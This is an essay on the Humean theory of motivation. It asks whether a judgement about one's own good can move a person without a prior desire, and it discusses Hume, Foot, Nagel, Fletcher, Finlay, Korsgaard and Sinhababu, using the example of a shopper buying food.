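# Whether an agent must already desire an end to be moved by the judgement that an action serves it

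## The question, and three things it can mean

When someone buys food today to avoid being hungry tomorrow, she seems to act on both a belief that she will go hungry unless she shops and a desire not to go hungry. The Humean theory of motivation, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), is the view that no belief moves a person to act unless she also has a desire that the action would serve. Its opponents hold that some judgements, above all those about a person's own good, can move her by themselves or create whatever desire she needs.

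The shopper comes from a 1972 paper by the English philosopher Philippa Foot (in her version it is a man), which Pigden quotes at length in *A Niggle at Nagel*. If beliefs move only people who already have a matching desire, then learning that there is ice cream in the fridge will move only those who want ice cream, and learning that a neighbour is in pain will move only those who already care. Philosophers who want morality to motivate everyone would like a case where a judgement moves people whatever they want. Prudence seems the best place to find one, but nearly everyone cares about her own future, so it is hard to tell whether that concern or the judgement gets the shopper to the shop.

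### Hume's claim

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason by itself "can never be a motive to any action of the will". By reason he means the faculty that finds out what is true, and he distinguishes two uses of it. The first is demonstration, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes, but only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The second is learning about causes and effects from experience, which is the use that matters for the shopper.

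On Hume's account, roughly, the prospect of hunger gives her an aversion, which spreads to whatever she finds to be causally connected with hunger. She works out by reasoning that the empty cupboard will lead to hunger and that a trip to the shop will prevent it, so she has an impulse to go to the shop. If she learns that the shop is shut, her reasoning changes and her action changes with it. But her reasoning has only directed an impulse that came from elsewhere. If she had been indifferent to both hunger and shops, knowing that a trip to the shop prevents hunger would not have moved her to go.

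Hume inferred from this that reason cannot hold back a passion either, since only a contrary impulse can do that and reason has none to give. What people describe as a struggle between reason and passion must therefore be a struggle between two passions, one of them so calm that they mistake it for reason. Among the calm passions he listed "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil". This is his answer to anyone who objects that the shopper feels nothing in particular on her way to the supermarket. The answer is fair, but it makes the desire harder to establish. If a desire need not be felt, the evidence for it has to come from its effects, and opponents attribute the most obvious effect, the trip itself, to her judgement alone.

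Hume also argued that a passion cannot contradict reason, because it does not represent anything. Someone who is angry is no more making a claim about the world than someone who is thirsty or over five feet tall. A passion therefore cannot be false, and only something that can be false can contradict reason. Hume allowed people to call a passion unreasonable only as a loose way of saying that it rests on a mistaken belief, either that something exists or that a certain means will work. So on his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledg'd lesser good" to the greater.

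The important word there is "acknowledg'd". Suppose the shopper correctly judges that a hungry tomorrow would be much worse for her than a dull hour of shopping, and stays on the sofa anyway. On Hume's view, nothing is wrong with her reasoning. But his remark is about which of two affections is stronger, so it does not show that the judgement carries no pull at all. She could judge the shopping better for her and feel some pull towards it, but feel a stronger pull towards the sofa.

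### The terms

An end is what an agent aims at, and a means is an action that serves it. The shopper's end is to avoid going hungry tomorrow, and her means is buying food. A means-end belief is a belief that doing one thing would bring about another or make it more likely. A prudential judgement is a judgement about what is good or bad for oneself, or what one should do for one's own sake, such as "going hungry tomorrow would be bad for me".

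Foot's sentence mentions only the means-end belief. Someone who plans to fast tomorrow for religious reasons may have the same belief, that he will be hungry unless he shops, and stay at home because of it. So people with the same means-end belief can act in opposite ways, as a Humean would expect. The prudential judgement is the better candidate for one that moves someone by itself.

Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory makes a desire a disposition to act. In its simplest form, the theory counts too many dispositions as desires, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not desire to. The usual solution is to define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. In Pigden's fuller version, a desire is the ground of a bundle of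 dispositions, including dispositions to clear away obstacles and to want not to meet them. By that standard, a shopper who desires not to be hungry tomorrow would also order a delivery if her car broke down and accept if a neighbour offered dinner.

Other theories tie desire to the pleasure a person takes in a prospect, to the prospect's seeming good to her, or to a kind of learning. The dispositional theory is the natural starting point because it assumes the least about what goes on in her mind. But philosophers such as John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon think that judging something to be good can also dispose a person to act. If they are right, that judgement is a desire under the dispositional theory, and the Humean view is true by definition, which would satisfy neither side.

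### What moves her and what would justify her

The word "reason" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action and help to justify it, from motivating reasons, which a person acts for. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that fact favours the tax and may also be a finance minister's reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but doesn't justify the tax. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, but she hasn't, and nothing favours killing her.

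The explanation of why Othello killed Desdemona is a further item: he believed she was unfaithful. That he believed this is a fact about his mind, but he was thinking about her, not about his mind.

Suppose the shopper's flatmate filled the fridge this morning without telling her. Nothing favours the trip any more, but she goes anyway. The Humean theory is about what moves her to go, whether the fridge is full or empty. A person can consistently hold that tomorrow's hunger would justify the shopping whether or not the shopper cares about it, and that only a desire could make her go.

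The encyclopedia uses "motivating reason" to mean a consideration in the light of which someone acts. In this sense, the shopper's reason is that she will otherwise be hungry. Her desire is not one of her reasons, since she is thinking about food and not about what she wants. But she might still need a desire for that consideration to matter to her, because this definition only settles what philosophers call a reason.

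A change of opinion in the field also leaves open what has to be true of a person before a reason can move her. The American philosopher Donald Davidson took a person's reason to be a pair of mental states, a belief and a "pro-attitude", which is roughly a desire. That view was once dominant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes it as a minority position. Those who gave it up changed their minds about what sort of thing a reason is, which is a different question.

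### Presence, priority and separate components

"She must already desire it" runs together three claims that can come apart.

The *presence claim* is that whenever an agent acts for an end, we can truly ascribe to her a desire for that end. Foot granted this, though she was not a Humean on this point. She wrote that of course the shopper wants to avoid being hungry, but that "want" here "indicates a motivational direction and nothing more". If "desire" means only this, the claim is very hard to deny but has very little content. A lecturer whose notes appear on MIT OpenCourseWare points out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then there is a desire whenever anyone acts.

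The worry is that Humeans win agreement using this thin sense of desire and then treat it as agreement about a thicker one. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, takes the worry seriously and commits himself to a thicker sense, in which desire also brings pleasure and displeasure and directs attention. But if desire involves this much, the presence claim could be false. Pigden, a critic of the anti-Humeans, thinks a person could conceivably do one thing because it leads to an end without being disposed to do anything else that leads there. For example, a shopper might walk to the supermarket because otherwise she will be hungry, but would not open the tin of soup in her cupboard if she remembered it. Pigden finds this sort of agent "psychologically weird", and perhaps deeply irrational, but not impossible.

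The *priority claim* is that a desire which existed before the judgement must be among the causes of the action. Suppose a careful shopper has hated going hungry for years. At noon she notices that her cupboard is bare, and she goes out to buy food. A carefree shopper rarely thinks about tomorrow. At noon she happens to consider what tomorrow will be like with a bare cupboard, concludes that it will be bad for her, and only then comes to want to avoid it. She goes out too. While they are walking to the shop, both want not to be hungry, so the presence claim holds for both. The priority claim fits the careful shopper. To defend it in the carefree shopper's case, a Humean has to say that the story leaves out an earlier desire that helped cause her to go out, perhaps a very general desire for her own comfort.

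The American philosopher Thomas Nagel used the case of prudence to argue that no such earlier desire is needed, and his argument persuaded Foot. Sinhababu's stronger Humean theory adds that reasoning changes desires only when a desire is among its starting points. This rules out the carefree shopper, at least if she got her new desire by reasoning.

Those who reject the priority claim explain the carefree shopper's action in different ways. Some would say that her judgement produced a real desire, which then moved her to act. McDowell holds that ascribing a desire in such cases is "simply consequential" on taking the person to act for the reason she does, so the desire is not an additional part of what moves her. On his view, one could not keep the shopper at home by taking something away from her while leaving her judgement in place.

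It is not clear that Hume himself held the priority claim. He wrote that aversion arises "from the prospect of pain or pleasure", which sounds like the carefree shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* interprets him as holding that ideas of pains and pleasures cause the motivating passions when a person believes that those pains and pleasures exist or will exist. Some recent commentators conclude that, for Hume, a belief about future pain can produce a desire on its own. *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy* (2012) replies that their reading sets Hume against the modern Humeans. It also appeals to his later works, where he traced all motivation to "taste", which the paper distinguishes from belief. The *Treatise* alone seems to allow either reading, since the "general appetite to good" could be the earlier desire. Whichever reading is right, the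 modern theory needs its own arguments.

The *separate-component claim* is that the desire must be a distinct part of the agent's psychology that could vary while her beliefs stayed the same. The carefree shopper might have a twin who shares all her beliefs, including the belief that hunger tomorrow will be bad for her, but feels no inclination to go out. If such a twin is possible, the two women differ in something other than belief, and "desire" is the obvious name for it. An opponent will answer that the twin does not really judge that hunger would be bad for her and is only repeating the words.

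Knowing when the desire began would not settle whether it is a separate component. The carefree shopper's new desire might be a separate state that her judgement produced. Then the priority claim would be false and the separate-component claim true. Or the careful shopper's lifelong view of hunger might be a single state that both represents hunger as bad and moves her to avoid it. She would then have had a desire all along, but not as a separate part. The separate-component claim is about how an agent is built, so it matters whether it covers every possible agent or only people. Some Humeans regard their theory as a truth about the concept of action. Sinhababu defends it only as a truth about what humans do and are psychologically able to do, so an agent built differently would not refute him.

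The separate-component claim is hard to test on people. Nobody can remove a shopper's dislike of hunger while holding her beliefs fixed, and her likes and dislikes were in place long before any philosopher asked about them. An artificial agent is easier to test because its engineers can list its parts and know how it was trained, which in reinforcement learning means adjusting the agent according to a score for its results. They can therefore ask whether anything in the finished agent functions as a desire, and whether they could change it without changing the rest. They can't answer this from the list alone, since it may consist of a great many numbers, none labelled "belief" or "desire".

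## Judgements about one's own good and how closely they go with motivation

Judgements about one's own good seemed the most likely to move people by themselves. Whether they are depends partly on their content and on how reliably motivation accompanies them.

### What a prudential judgement says

As Brown notes in *A Plea for Prudence*, philosophers use "prudence" for the standpoint from which things count as good or bad for someone. In ordinary English, the word means caution. Leaving a safe job can be prudent in the philosophical sense if it makes the person's life go better.

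Guy Fletcher, in *Taking Prudence Seriously*, calls judgements like "going hungry tomorrow would be bad for me" evaluative, and judgements like "for my own sake, I should go to the shop" deontic. For such a judgement to move someone, she also has to know that it is about herself. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, point out that someone called Jane can think "Jane is tired" without noticing that the thought is about her. Similarly, someone who sees an empty cupboard and thinks that its owner will go hungry probably won't go to the shop if she doesn't realise that the cupboard is hers.

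Philosophers disagree about whether judgements about one's own good are normative, meaning roughly that they concern how things ought to be or what there is reason to do, rather than only describing how things are. Bart Streumer compares harm and benefit with beauty. A painting's beauty can be a reason to look at it, but he denies that this makes beauty a normative property. Similarly, "that's a snake" describes an animal, although it usually gives the hearer a reason to step back. If "that would be bad for me" works the same way, it would be unsurprising for it to move only people who already care about staying well.

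Fletcher argues that prudential judgements are normative in the way that moral judgements are. He takes moral judgements as a clear case, picks out four features that philosophers cite when they call them normative, and looks for the same features in prudential judgements. He does not start from a definition of "normative" because most definitions favour one side of an existing dispute. Defining normative judgements as desire-like states, for instance, would settle in advance whether they can move people.

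The most obvious similarity between moral and prudential judgements is that people use "good", "ought" and "must" in both. They also seem to share a kind of authority. Someone who accepts that an action would be wrong usually treats this as settling whether to do it, or at least as counting against it. Fletcher thinks that prudential judgements have the same authority, but that this is hard to see when moral demands outweigh them. When nothing moral is at stake, as when the shopper chooses between the shop and the sofa, people treat the fact that one option is much worse for them as settling what they ought to do.

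In an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, a novelist happily believes that her book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of her friends could agree about all of these facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for her, without either of them misusing the words "good for her".

The remaining marker is a close connection with feeling and motivation. People expect someone who judges an option best for herself to prefer it, and think something has gone wrong with her if she doesn't. This marker matters most here, but Fletcher says in a note that he has deliberately kept "close connection" vague. Even a philosopher who denies that judgements move anyone could accept the connection as a correlation. The markers are therefore evidence that prudential judgements are normative, but they do not establish what moves the people who make them.

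### Why prudence looks like the better case

Internalism about prudential judgement is the view that judging something good for oneself necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational agent. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. Fletcher remarks in a note that every form of internalism is more plausible for prudence than for morality.

In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus thinks that justice is roughly whatever serves the powerful, and he is not moved at all by the thought of what it demands. Readers have no trouble understanding him. It is much harder to understand a man who sincerely thinks that going without food will be terrible for him but does not care at all.

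But a Humean would expect this difference too. Faraci and McPherson describe an externalist explanation of why people usually have some motivation to do what they think they ought to do. Most people have overlapping ordinary motives, such as kindness, self-interest and concern for particular people, and at least one of them usually favours the action. The shopper may dislike stomach cramps, need energy for work and want to avoid snapping at her children, and any of these would get her to the shop. Motives like these are probably more common and more constant than moral ones. If so, prudential judgements would go more closely with motivation than moral judgements do, even if no judgement moved anyone by itself.

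The case for internalism also depends on the kind of prudential judgement. Ridge (2024), in *Normativity, prudence and welfare*, accepts Fletcher's case for internalism about deontic judgements but rejects it for evaluative ones. He imagines someone who knows that a mutual fund would be best for her long-term welfare but asks why she should care. The person who cashes in the investment will have few of her present memories, plans and values, so she feels no closer to that person than to a stranger. This reasoning comes from Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological connectedness is what matters in survival, and that it can be rational to care less about one's future self as the connections weaken.

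Another of Ridge's characters accepts that investing would be best for him but wants to give the money to charity, because he sees no reason to favour himself over anyone else. Both may be wrong, but neither seems to misunderstand the word "welfare". If the shopper can think "hunger will be bad for me, but why should that matter now?" without confusion, then judging that something is bad for her does not by itself settle what to do. Ridge is discussing reasons, not motivation, but his argument removes one ground for thinking that the evaluative judgement in itself involves motivation.

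The deontic judgement is a stronger candidate for a close link with motivation. Ridge agrees that it would be irrational to judge that prudence requires an action, see no reason against it, and remain indifferent. In his later book *Dear Prudence* (2021), Fletcher defends internalism about such judgements, the view that a rational agent who judges that she prudentially ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Brown objects that Fletcher's discussion relies on treating prudence as a separate standpoint with demands of its own. On one alternative view, what someone prudentially ought to do is just what she ought to do if only her own good counted. A mother who thinks many other things count may be as little moved by that conclusion as by advice for someone else's situation.

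### Caring about what is good and being moved by thinking it good

Many philosophers find a different view, also called "internalism", attractive. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls it existence internalism, the view that nothing is good for a person unless she does, or could, respond positively to it. Peter Railton wrote that denying this would yield "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Existence internalism is about what it takes for something to be good for a person, whereas judgement internalism, the view at issue in this section, is about what happens when she thinks that something is good for her.

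Hawkins illustrates existence internalism with Samia, a newspaper writer who takes no pleasure in writing, feels drained by it and sees no value in it. It is very hard to believe that writing is now good in itself for her. Hawkins concludes that someone who has a good and is aware of it must respond to it positively or have a continuing attachment to it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known.

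Even if this is right, and supper tomorrow will be good for the shopper partly because she will enjoy it, thinking today about that supper need not give her any motivation to go to the shop. Hawkins denies that people must have any motivation to pursue goods they do not have yet. One of her examples is Martha, an artist with recurring depression. Medication would give Martha a better life overall, but it would change her personality and make her less creative. She could know exactly what that life would contain and still have no inclination to take the medication, because she does not identify with the person she would become.

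Martha is not a counterexample to judgement internalism either, because she knows what the new life would contain but need not judge it better for her. Nor is Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, Maud would be better off softening her beliefs, but she does not judge that she would be and has no motivation to try. According to judgement internalism, Maud's own view of what is good for her would motivate her even if it is false, so she might have some motivation to fast because she thinks fasting is good for her, even though it does her no good. Hawkins takes no position on whether judgement internalism is true, and warns that intuitions about the two views are easy to confuse.

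The philosopher Connie Rosati has a more elaborate version of existence internalism that covers future goods. On her view, something is good for a person only if the person would want it for her actual self when thinking under ideal conditions, perhaps with full information and perfect rationality. The person must also care, in her ordinary state of mind, about what she would want under those conditions. This comes closer to a claim about motivation, because if the shopper discovered that her ideal self would want her to buy food, she would have some motivation to buy it. But that motivation would come from her existing concern for what her ideal self would want, which a Humean could reasonably call a desire.

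### If what is good for people is getting what they want

According to the simplest desire theory of welfare, something is good for a person if and only if it fulfils one of her desires, and it is good for her because it does so. This seems to let the Humean avoid asking whether a judgement about one's own good could move someone without a desire. If food tomorrow is good for the shopper because it would fulfil a desire of hers, then she has a desire for it whenever she correctly judges that it would be good for her.

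But the desire may not exist yet. The shopper has no appetite after a large lunch. Tomorrow evening she will want food, and if there is none in the house, that desire will go unfulfilled. A desire theorist who counts future desires can say that shopping today is good for her, whatever she wants today.

In a passage that Fletcher quotes, the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered advice to serve a person's future desires when that person does not have "even a present desire that his future desires should be satisfied". Mackie called such advice a categorical imperative, meaning an instruction that applies to someone whatever he now wants. Nagel's argument about prudence also starts from future desires.

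Most people have a general desire that their future desires be satisfied, and a Humean can say that this desire moves the shopper. That may well be true, but it is an additional claim about her psychology, and the desire theory of welfare does not imply it.

More refined desire theories widen the gap between judgements about one's own good and motivation. As Hawkins explains, people often get what they wanted and then see no value in it, so many theorists now define a person's good by what she would want for herself if she were better informed. A correct judgement about her good would then concern what she would want if better informed, which she may not want now.

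Even where the theory is about present desires, believing that one has a desire is different from having it. A woman whose therapist tells her that she wants to reconcile with her father might believe it when it is false. If she accepts the simple desire theory, she will judge that reconciling would be good for her, even though she doesn't desire it. Most people who make prudential judgements don't have a theory of welfare in mind. Brown makes the similar point that an alien who learned only that our word "water" refers to H2O would know little about how we think of the stuff that fills rivers and that we drink when thirsty. So even a correct theory of what makes things good for people may not describe what they are thinking when they judge something good.

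### Reasons that may not move anyone

Fletcher uses cases to argue against a different Humean view, which is about normative reasons. On this view, a person has a reason to do something only if it would help to fulfil one of her desires, and the desire explains why she has the reason.

In one example, Depressed Dave is so severely ill that he has no desire that staying alive would fulfil, but with medical help he would go on to have a much better life. In another, Cult Colin grew up in a cult and believes that his suffering is necessary for the sake of humanity. Escaping would fulfil none of his desires, but it would make his life far better. It is very hard to believe that Dave has no reason to get help and that Colin has no reason to leave. If anything, Dave's need for help seems more urgent because his depression has taken away every desire that staying alive would fulfil.

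The cases are persuasive, but they are about whether Dave and Colin have a reason to act, not whether anything would move them to do so. Fletcher does not say that Dave thinks treatment would be good for him, and Colin might think that escape would be a disaster. Someone who accepts the Humean theory of motivation can agree that Dave has an excellent reason to see a doctor, but add that he won't be motivated to go because he has no desire for anything a doctor could bring about.

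Another of Fletcher's cases is closer to motivation. Belinda is choosing between two careers that would fulfil equally many of her desires, all equally strong, but one would be much better for her. Fletcher asks whether she could choose it for that reason. A Humean would naturally explain such a choice by a desire for her own good, but if she had that desire, her desires would not have been evenly balanced. Anyone who thinks she could choose the better career for its benefits without that desire has already rejected the Humean theory of motivation. The case therefore clarifies the disagreement but gives a Humean no independent reason to concede.

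### The listless person

Externalists' favourite example is a person who sees what would be good but feels no pull towards it. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (Swartzer 2015) traces it to Michael Stocker and Alfred Mele. Stocker listed tiredness, apathy and despair among the conditions in which a person "sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will or strength to pursue it. Such a person need not have changed her view of what is good.

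Mele imagines a woman called Eve whose husband and children have died unexpectedly. She still believes she has a duty to look after her sick uncle, but she has no motivation to do it. Eve's belief is a moral one, but we can easily imagine a prudential version in which she also thinks a proper meal would do her good and has no inclination to make one. Faraci and McPherson make the same connection, observing that a depressed person will also struggle to do what he judges would make him feel better.

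If Eve is possible, her case alone is enough to show that motivation does not always accompany prudential judgement. Whether real patients are like her is a separate question, although *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011) argues that only the actual disorder, not an imagined form of listlessness, could make the counterexample credible.

Internalists can answer that Eve has some motivation to eat, but so little that even she does not notice it. This is hard to refute, since internalism requires only some motivation, however weak. But if this motivation makes no difference to what Eve does, says or feels, there is little reason to believe in it. Internalists can also say that Eve, like the carefree shopper's unmotivated twin, is only repeating the words. That may be true of some people, but it is not very convincing in Eve's case, because she cooked for that reason until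 last month.

Even if Eve does judge that a meal would do her good, Swartzer argues, her lack of motivation does not show that grief has removed a separate desire and left the judgement in place. A judgement that can occur without motivation may still be the source of motivation in other cases. To rule this out, the externalist needs a further principle, such as the one that the philosopher Michael Smith relied on: if someone can be in a state without being motivated, that state cannot be what ultimately moves anyone.

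Swartzer thinks that such a principle would count against desires too. Suppose Eve still wants to see her sister, but is so depressed that she feels no inclination to call her. By Smith's principle, her desire to see her sister could never have moved her to call. A Humean will not accept that, and will probably say that depression has blocked the desire's usual effect. Faraci and McPherson compare this to a vase that remains fragile when packed safely in a box. But an internalist can then say the same about Eve's judgement that a meal would do her good. The example therefore counts against the claim that judgement always brings motivation, but gives much less support to the Humean claim that the motivation comes from something else.

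### Whether "rational" leaves anything to test

The more common reply is to restrict internalism to rational agents, as Fletcher does. According to Brown, Fletcher holds that someone with no motivation to do what she judged she prudentially ought to do would "manifest a failing". Eve's indifference would then be a symptom of irrationality, so she would no longer be a counterexample.

The claim that rational people are motivated by their judgements about their own good may be true by definition, if being so motivated is part of being rational. Faraci and McPherson try to avoid this problem by understanding rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed is irrational in this sense, and an observer can tell this without knowing anything about her motivation.

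With this understanding of rationality, one could in principle test the claim by checking whether Eve's beliefs are consistent, whether she draws sensible conclusions from them, and whether she can work out what would be good for her uncle. If she does all of this well and still has no inclination to eat, she looks like a rational person whose judgement does not move her.

An internalist will reply that Eve's indifference is incoherent. But it is not like believing that the shop is both open and closed, since those beliefs cannot both be true. Eve's judgement about the meal could be true whatever she feels about it, and her lack of appetite is not a claim, so it cannot contradict the judgement. Internalists therefore need another account of what is incoherent about her. Some compare her with a person who recognises that the evidence supports a conclusion but does not adjust her belief. Another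 proposal, a simple version of Smith's view, is that judging "I ought to eat" is believing that one would eat if one's attitudes were coherent. On that account, Eve's attitudes are not what she herself believes coherence requires.

These are serious proposals, but they turn internalism from a claim about what moves people into a standard for criticising them. If a lack of motivation is enough to make Eve incoherent, no observation of her could count against internalism, because any failure to act would only confirm that she was irrational. The standard is controversial, since Hume denied that preferring one's lesser good is contrary to reason. It also does not explain what moves a person who meets it. Her judgement may move her directly or produce a new desire, or it may be that all rational people already want their own good. A Humean about motivation could accept the last of these.

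Faraci and McPherson also discuss a version of internalism that refers to normal people instead of rational ones, where "normal" does not mean "typical". On this view, cases like Eve's are possible only against a background in which judgement and motivation go together. Eve learned to think of things as good for her while such thoughts still moved her, and lost the motivation later. By contrast, a man who learns to describe food, sleep and friendship as "good for me" without ever having felt drawn to any of them seems to have learned only what other people call good for him.

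This makes internalism partly a claim about how people learn to make prudential judgements, which is easier to investigate than whether Eve is rational. But a Humean can accept that claim too. Children want food and comfort long before they can talk, and they may learn what "good for me" means by hearing adults apply the phrase to things the children already want.

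## How a desire for an end moves someone to the means

If the shopper wants not to go hungry, a Humean still has to explain how that desire moves her to go to a shop. She does not want to go there for its own sake, and she may well dislike going.

### The mechanism

On the standard Humean account, if someone wants to avoid hunger tomorrow and believes that buying food today would prevent it, the desire and the belief together give her some motivation to buy food. She may still stay at home if something else motivates her more strongly.

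Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, makes this more exact. The pull of a desire towards an action depends on how strong the desire is and how much the person thinks the action would change the chance of satisfying it. The person does whatever has the greatest total pull. Suppose the shopper's aversion to hunger has a strength of 10, and she thinks a trip to the shop would raise her chance of eating tomorrow from 10% to 90%. That gives a pull of 8 towards going. If her wish to stay on the sofa has a pull of 5, she goes. If she suspects the shop is shut and thinks the trip would raise her chance only to 50%, the pull towards going falls to 4 and she stays. On this account, her belief about the trip changes how strongly her aversion to hunger pulls her towards going, but adds no pull of its own.

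Some actions may not require a belief about means. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, leaves open whether someone who simply wants to move her hand must also believe that by moving it she would move it.

### Finlay's soda machine

In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay asks why a desire for one thing should move someone to do another, using the example of a thirsty man who puts coins in a vending machine to get a soda. The puzzle comes from Nagel, who wrote that thirst "by itself does not motivate such technical undertakings". The man also needs to know about coins and machines, but Nagel thought this did not explain how his knowledge combines with his thirst to produce an action.

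Nagel saw no puzzle in a desire to drink leading someone to drink. But Finlay points out that even swallowing depends on a belief, since the drinker has to think there is liquid in their mouth. Many people also want things that are not actions. A mother wants her children to be happy, for example, and she would be just as satisfied if they became happy without her help. If desires could motivate people only to perform the actions they desire, hers could not motivate her to do anything.

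Finlay concludes that motivation towards an end must be motivation towards bringing it about. To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that it would help bring the end about, so someone motivated towards an end is already motivated towards whatever he believes to be a means to it. When a thirsty man puts coins in a slot to get a drink, his action seems remote from his thirst only under certain descriptions, such as "pushing metal discs through a slot". If someone asked him what he was doing, he would probably say that he was getting a drink.

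Wanting is still distinct from acting. According to Finlay, wanting something consists in mental activity directed at bringing it about, such as looking for means, making plans, or avoiding choices that would spoil its chances. In his example, Jason is in love with his brother's wife and never lets anyone see it. When someone offers him a job abroad, he briefly counts the separation from her as a reason to refuse, then recoils from the thought. This kind of mental activity comes before any outward action, so it can be one of the action's causes. It also leads naturally to action. Once the thirsty man has found a satisfactory way to get a drink, he is still seeking one only if he takes the next step, which is to put a coin in the slot. Other desires can stop him, for instance if his only coins are commemorative quarters that he would rather keep.

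One objection is that the explanation is now empty, because "he did it because he wanted something" follows from his having done it. Finlay agrees that that statement would be trivial, but says that naming the particular desire is not. The man might have put coins in the machine to get a soda, to get rid of his change or to impress a child.

A harder case comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thought we could imagine a being who works out the means to her ends without being motivated to take them. Finlay has to say that this being does not really desire her ends. That resembles the internalist's claim that the carefree shopper's unmotivated twin does not really judge that hunger would be bad for her. Finlay's claim has more support, because he has argued that motivation towards an end can only be motivation to take the means to it. But the argument assumes that motivation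 is essential to desire. A philosopher who thinks that desire is a feeling, or a judgement that something is good, can say that Korsgaard's being wants a soda but has no motivation to get one.

Even if Finlay is right, he has shown only that a desire for an end is enough to move someone to take the means. He says he has not defended the claim that every action comes from a desire. The shopper's judgement about her own good might still move her in some other way.

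### A further desire, or a principle of reason

Some Humeans would add another desire. Perhaps the thirsty man has a standing desire to take the means to his ends, whatever they are, which natural selection would favour. But this isn't a desire to put a coin in a slot, either. To get from it to the coin, he has to believe that inserting the coin is a means to one of his ends. He again has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and something has to move him from these to the action. If that requires another desire, the same problem arises for the new desire, and so on without end. If it doesn't, the additional desire was unnecessary.

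Another proposal is that when someone wants a soda and believes that inserting coins will get him one, the desire and belief produce a separate desire to insert the coins. That may well happen, but we still need to explain how wanting the soda made him want to insert the coins. A Humean can avoid a regress of explanations by saying that desire by its nature extends from an end to whatever the person believes is a means to it, which is close to Finlay's view.

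Korsgaard and Nagel think that rationality requires people to take the means to their ends, and that recognising this requirement can itself motivate someone. In their view, if people were moved to take the means only because human minds happen to work that way, it would be luck that they do what makes sense. On that account, a creature whose thirst led it to throw its coins down a drain, knowing that this would leave it without a drink, would merely have a different psychology. If Korsgaard and Nagel are right, even buying a soda involves motivation that does not come from desire, which would make it much easier to believe the same about prudence.

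But a principle can lead to a regress too. If "take the means to your ends" is just another of the thirsty man's beliefs, he could believe it and still not put in a coin. The rationalist has to say that accepting the principle already involves being ready to act on it. The Humean gives the same kind of answer, so the regress does not favour either side.

Korsgaard's better argument, as Russell explains it in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, is that Hume missed what she calls "true irrationality", in which someone fails to take obvious and readily available means to her own end. Hume thought that actions could be unreasonable only when they rested on false beliefs. Korsgaard's example is Howard, a man in his thirties who will be dead by fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He admits that many more happy years would be worth more to him than avoiding the needle, but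 needles horrify him and he refuses. Korsgaard argues that Hume cannot call this a failure, because if a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions show what he wants most, then Howard's end was to avoid the needle and he took the perfect means to it.

*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that the requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot stand alone, and that there must also be principles directing people to adopt certain ends. Wallace's view in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001) gives this some support. He thinks there is no genuine requirement to take the means to something one merely happens to desire. Finlay agrees with Wallace on that point, but argues in *Against All Reason?* that no version of the instrumental principle is a genuine requirement. He argues that people must be able to violate a genuine requirement and must also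 be able to be reasonably expected to follow it, and that no version of the principle meets both conditions.

The important question for the theory of motivation is whether a Humean can explain Howard's refusal. Korsgaard's argument works only if there is a single measure of what Howard wants most.

### What Sinhababu adds

Sinhababu holds that nobody acts without a desire, and that action requires no mental state besides a desire and a means-end belief. He also holds that reasoning can change someone's desires only if a desire is among its starting points. Michael Smith defends a weaker theory that omits the claim about reasoning and allows a belief about what one would want if fully rational to produce a new desire. Sinhababu objects that reason could then "raise an army of new desires" against the old ones, and would hardly be the slave of the passions.

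*Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) also describes when reasoning removes a desire. If the shopper comes to want to go to the shop because going would prevent hunger, and then learns that the shop is shut, she should stop wanting to go. Finlay would say that she never needed a separate desire to go, only a desire not to go hungry that was now directed at the shop.

Sinhababu's claim is only about reasoning, so it allows desires to arise in other ways, as appetite does when someone smells bread. If the thought of tomorrow's hunger triggered a new desire in the carefree shopper without her reasoning to it, she would not be a counterexample to his claim. She would still be a counterexample to the priority claim if no earlier desire helped to move her.

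On Sinhababu's account, a desire motivates someone and also affects her feelings and attention. It causes pleasure when she vividly imagines getting what she wants or thinks it has become more likely, and displeasure when the prospects get worse. It also draws her attention to things she associates with what she wants. All of these effects are stronger when she vividly sees or imagines what she wants.

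Aversions are desires too, but they feel different. Someone who wants a good dinner feels delight or disappointment as the chances change, while someone who wants to avoid hunger feels relief or anxiety. The shopper can therefore say truthfully, "I don't want to go shopping, but I have to". The thought of the supermarket doesn't delight her, but her aversion to hunger can still move her to go. A Humean would expect her to feel uneasy when she sees the bare cupboard, to notice the takeaway leaflet on the doormat, and to feel some relief when she reads that the shop is open until ten.

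A desire can also move someone to the means without her feeling anything. Sinhababu gives the example of getting dressed in the morning. His aversion to being naked in public motivates him to put on clothes without causing any feeling. When he imagines himself naked in public, he feels bad but isn't motivated to do anything. Motivation and feeling can occur separately because a belief about means triggers the motivation, while new evidence or a vivid image triggers the feeling.

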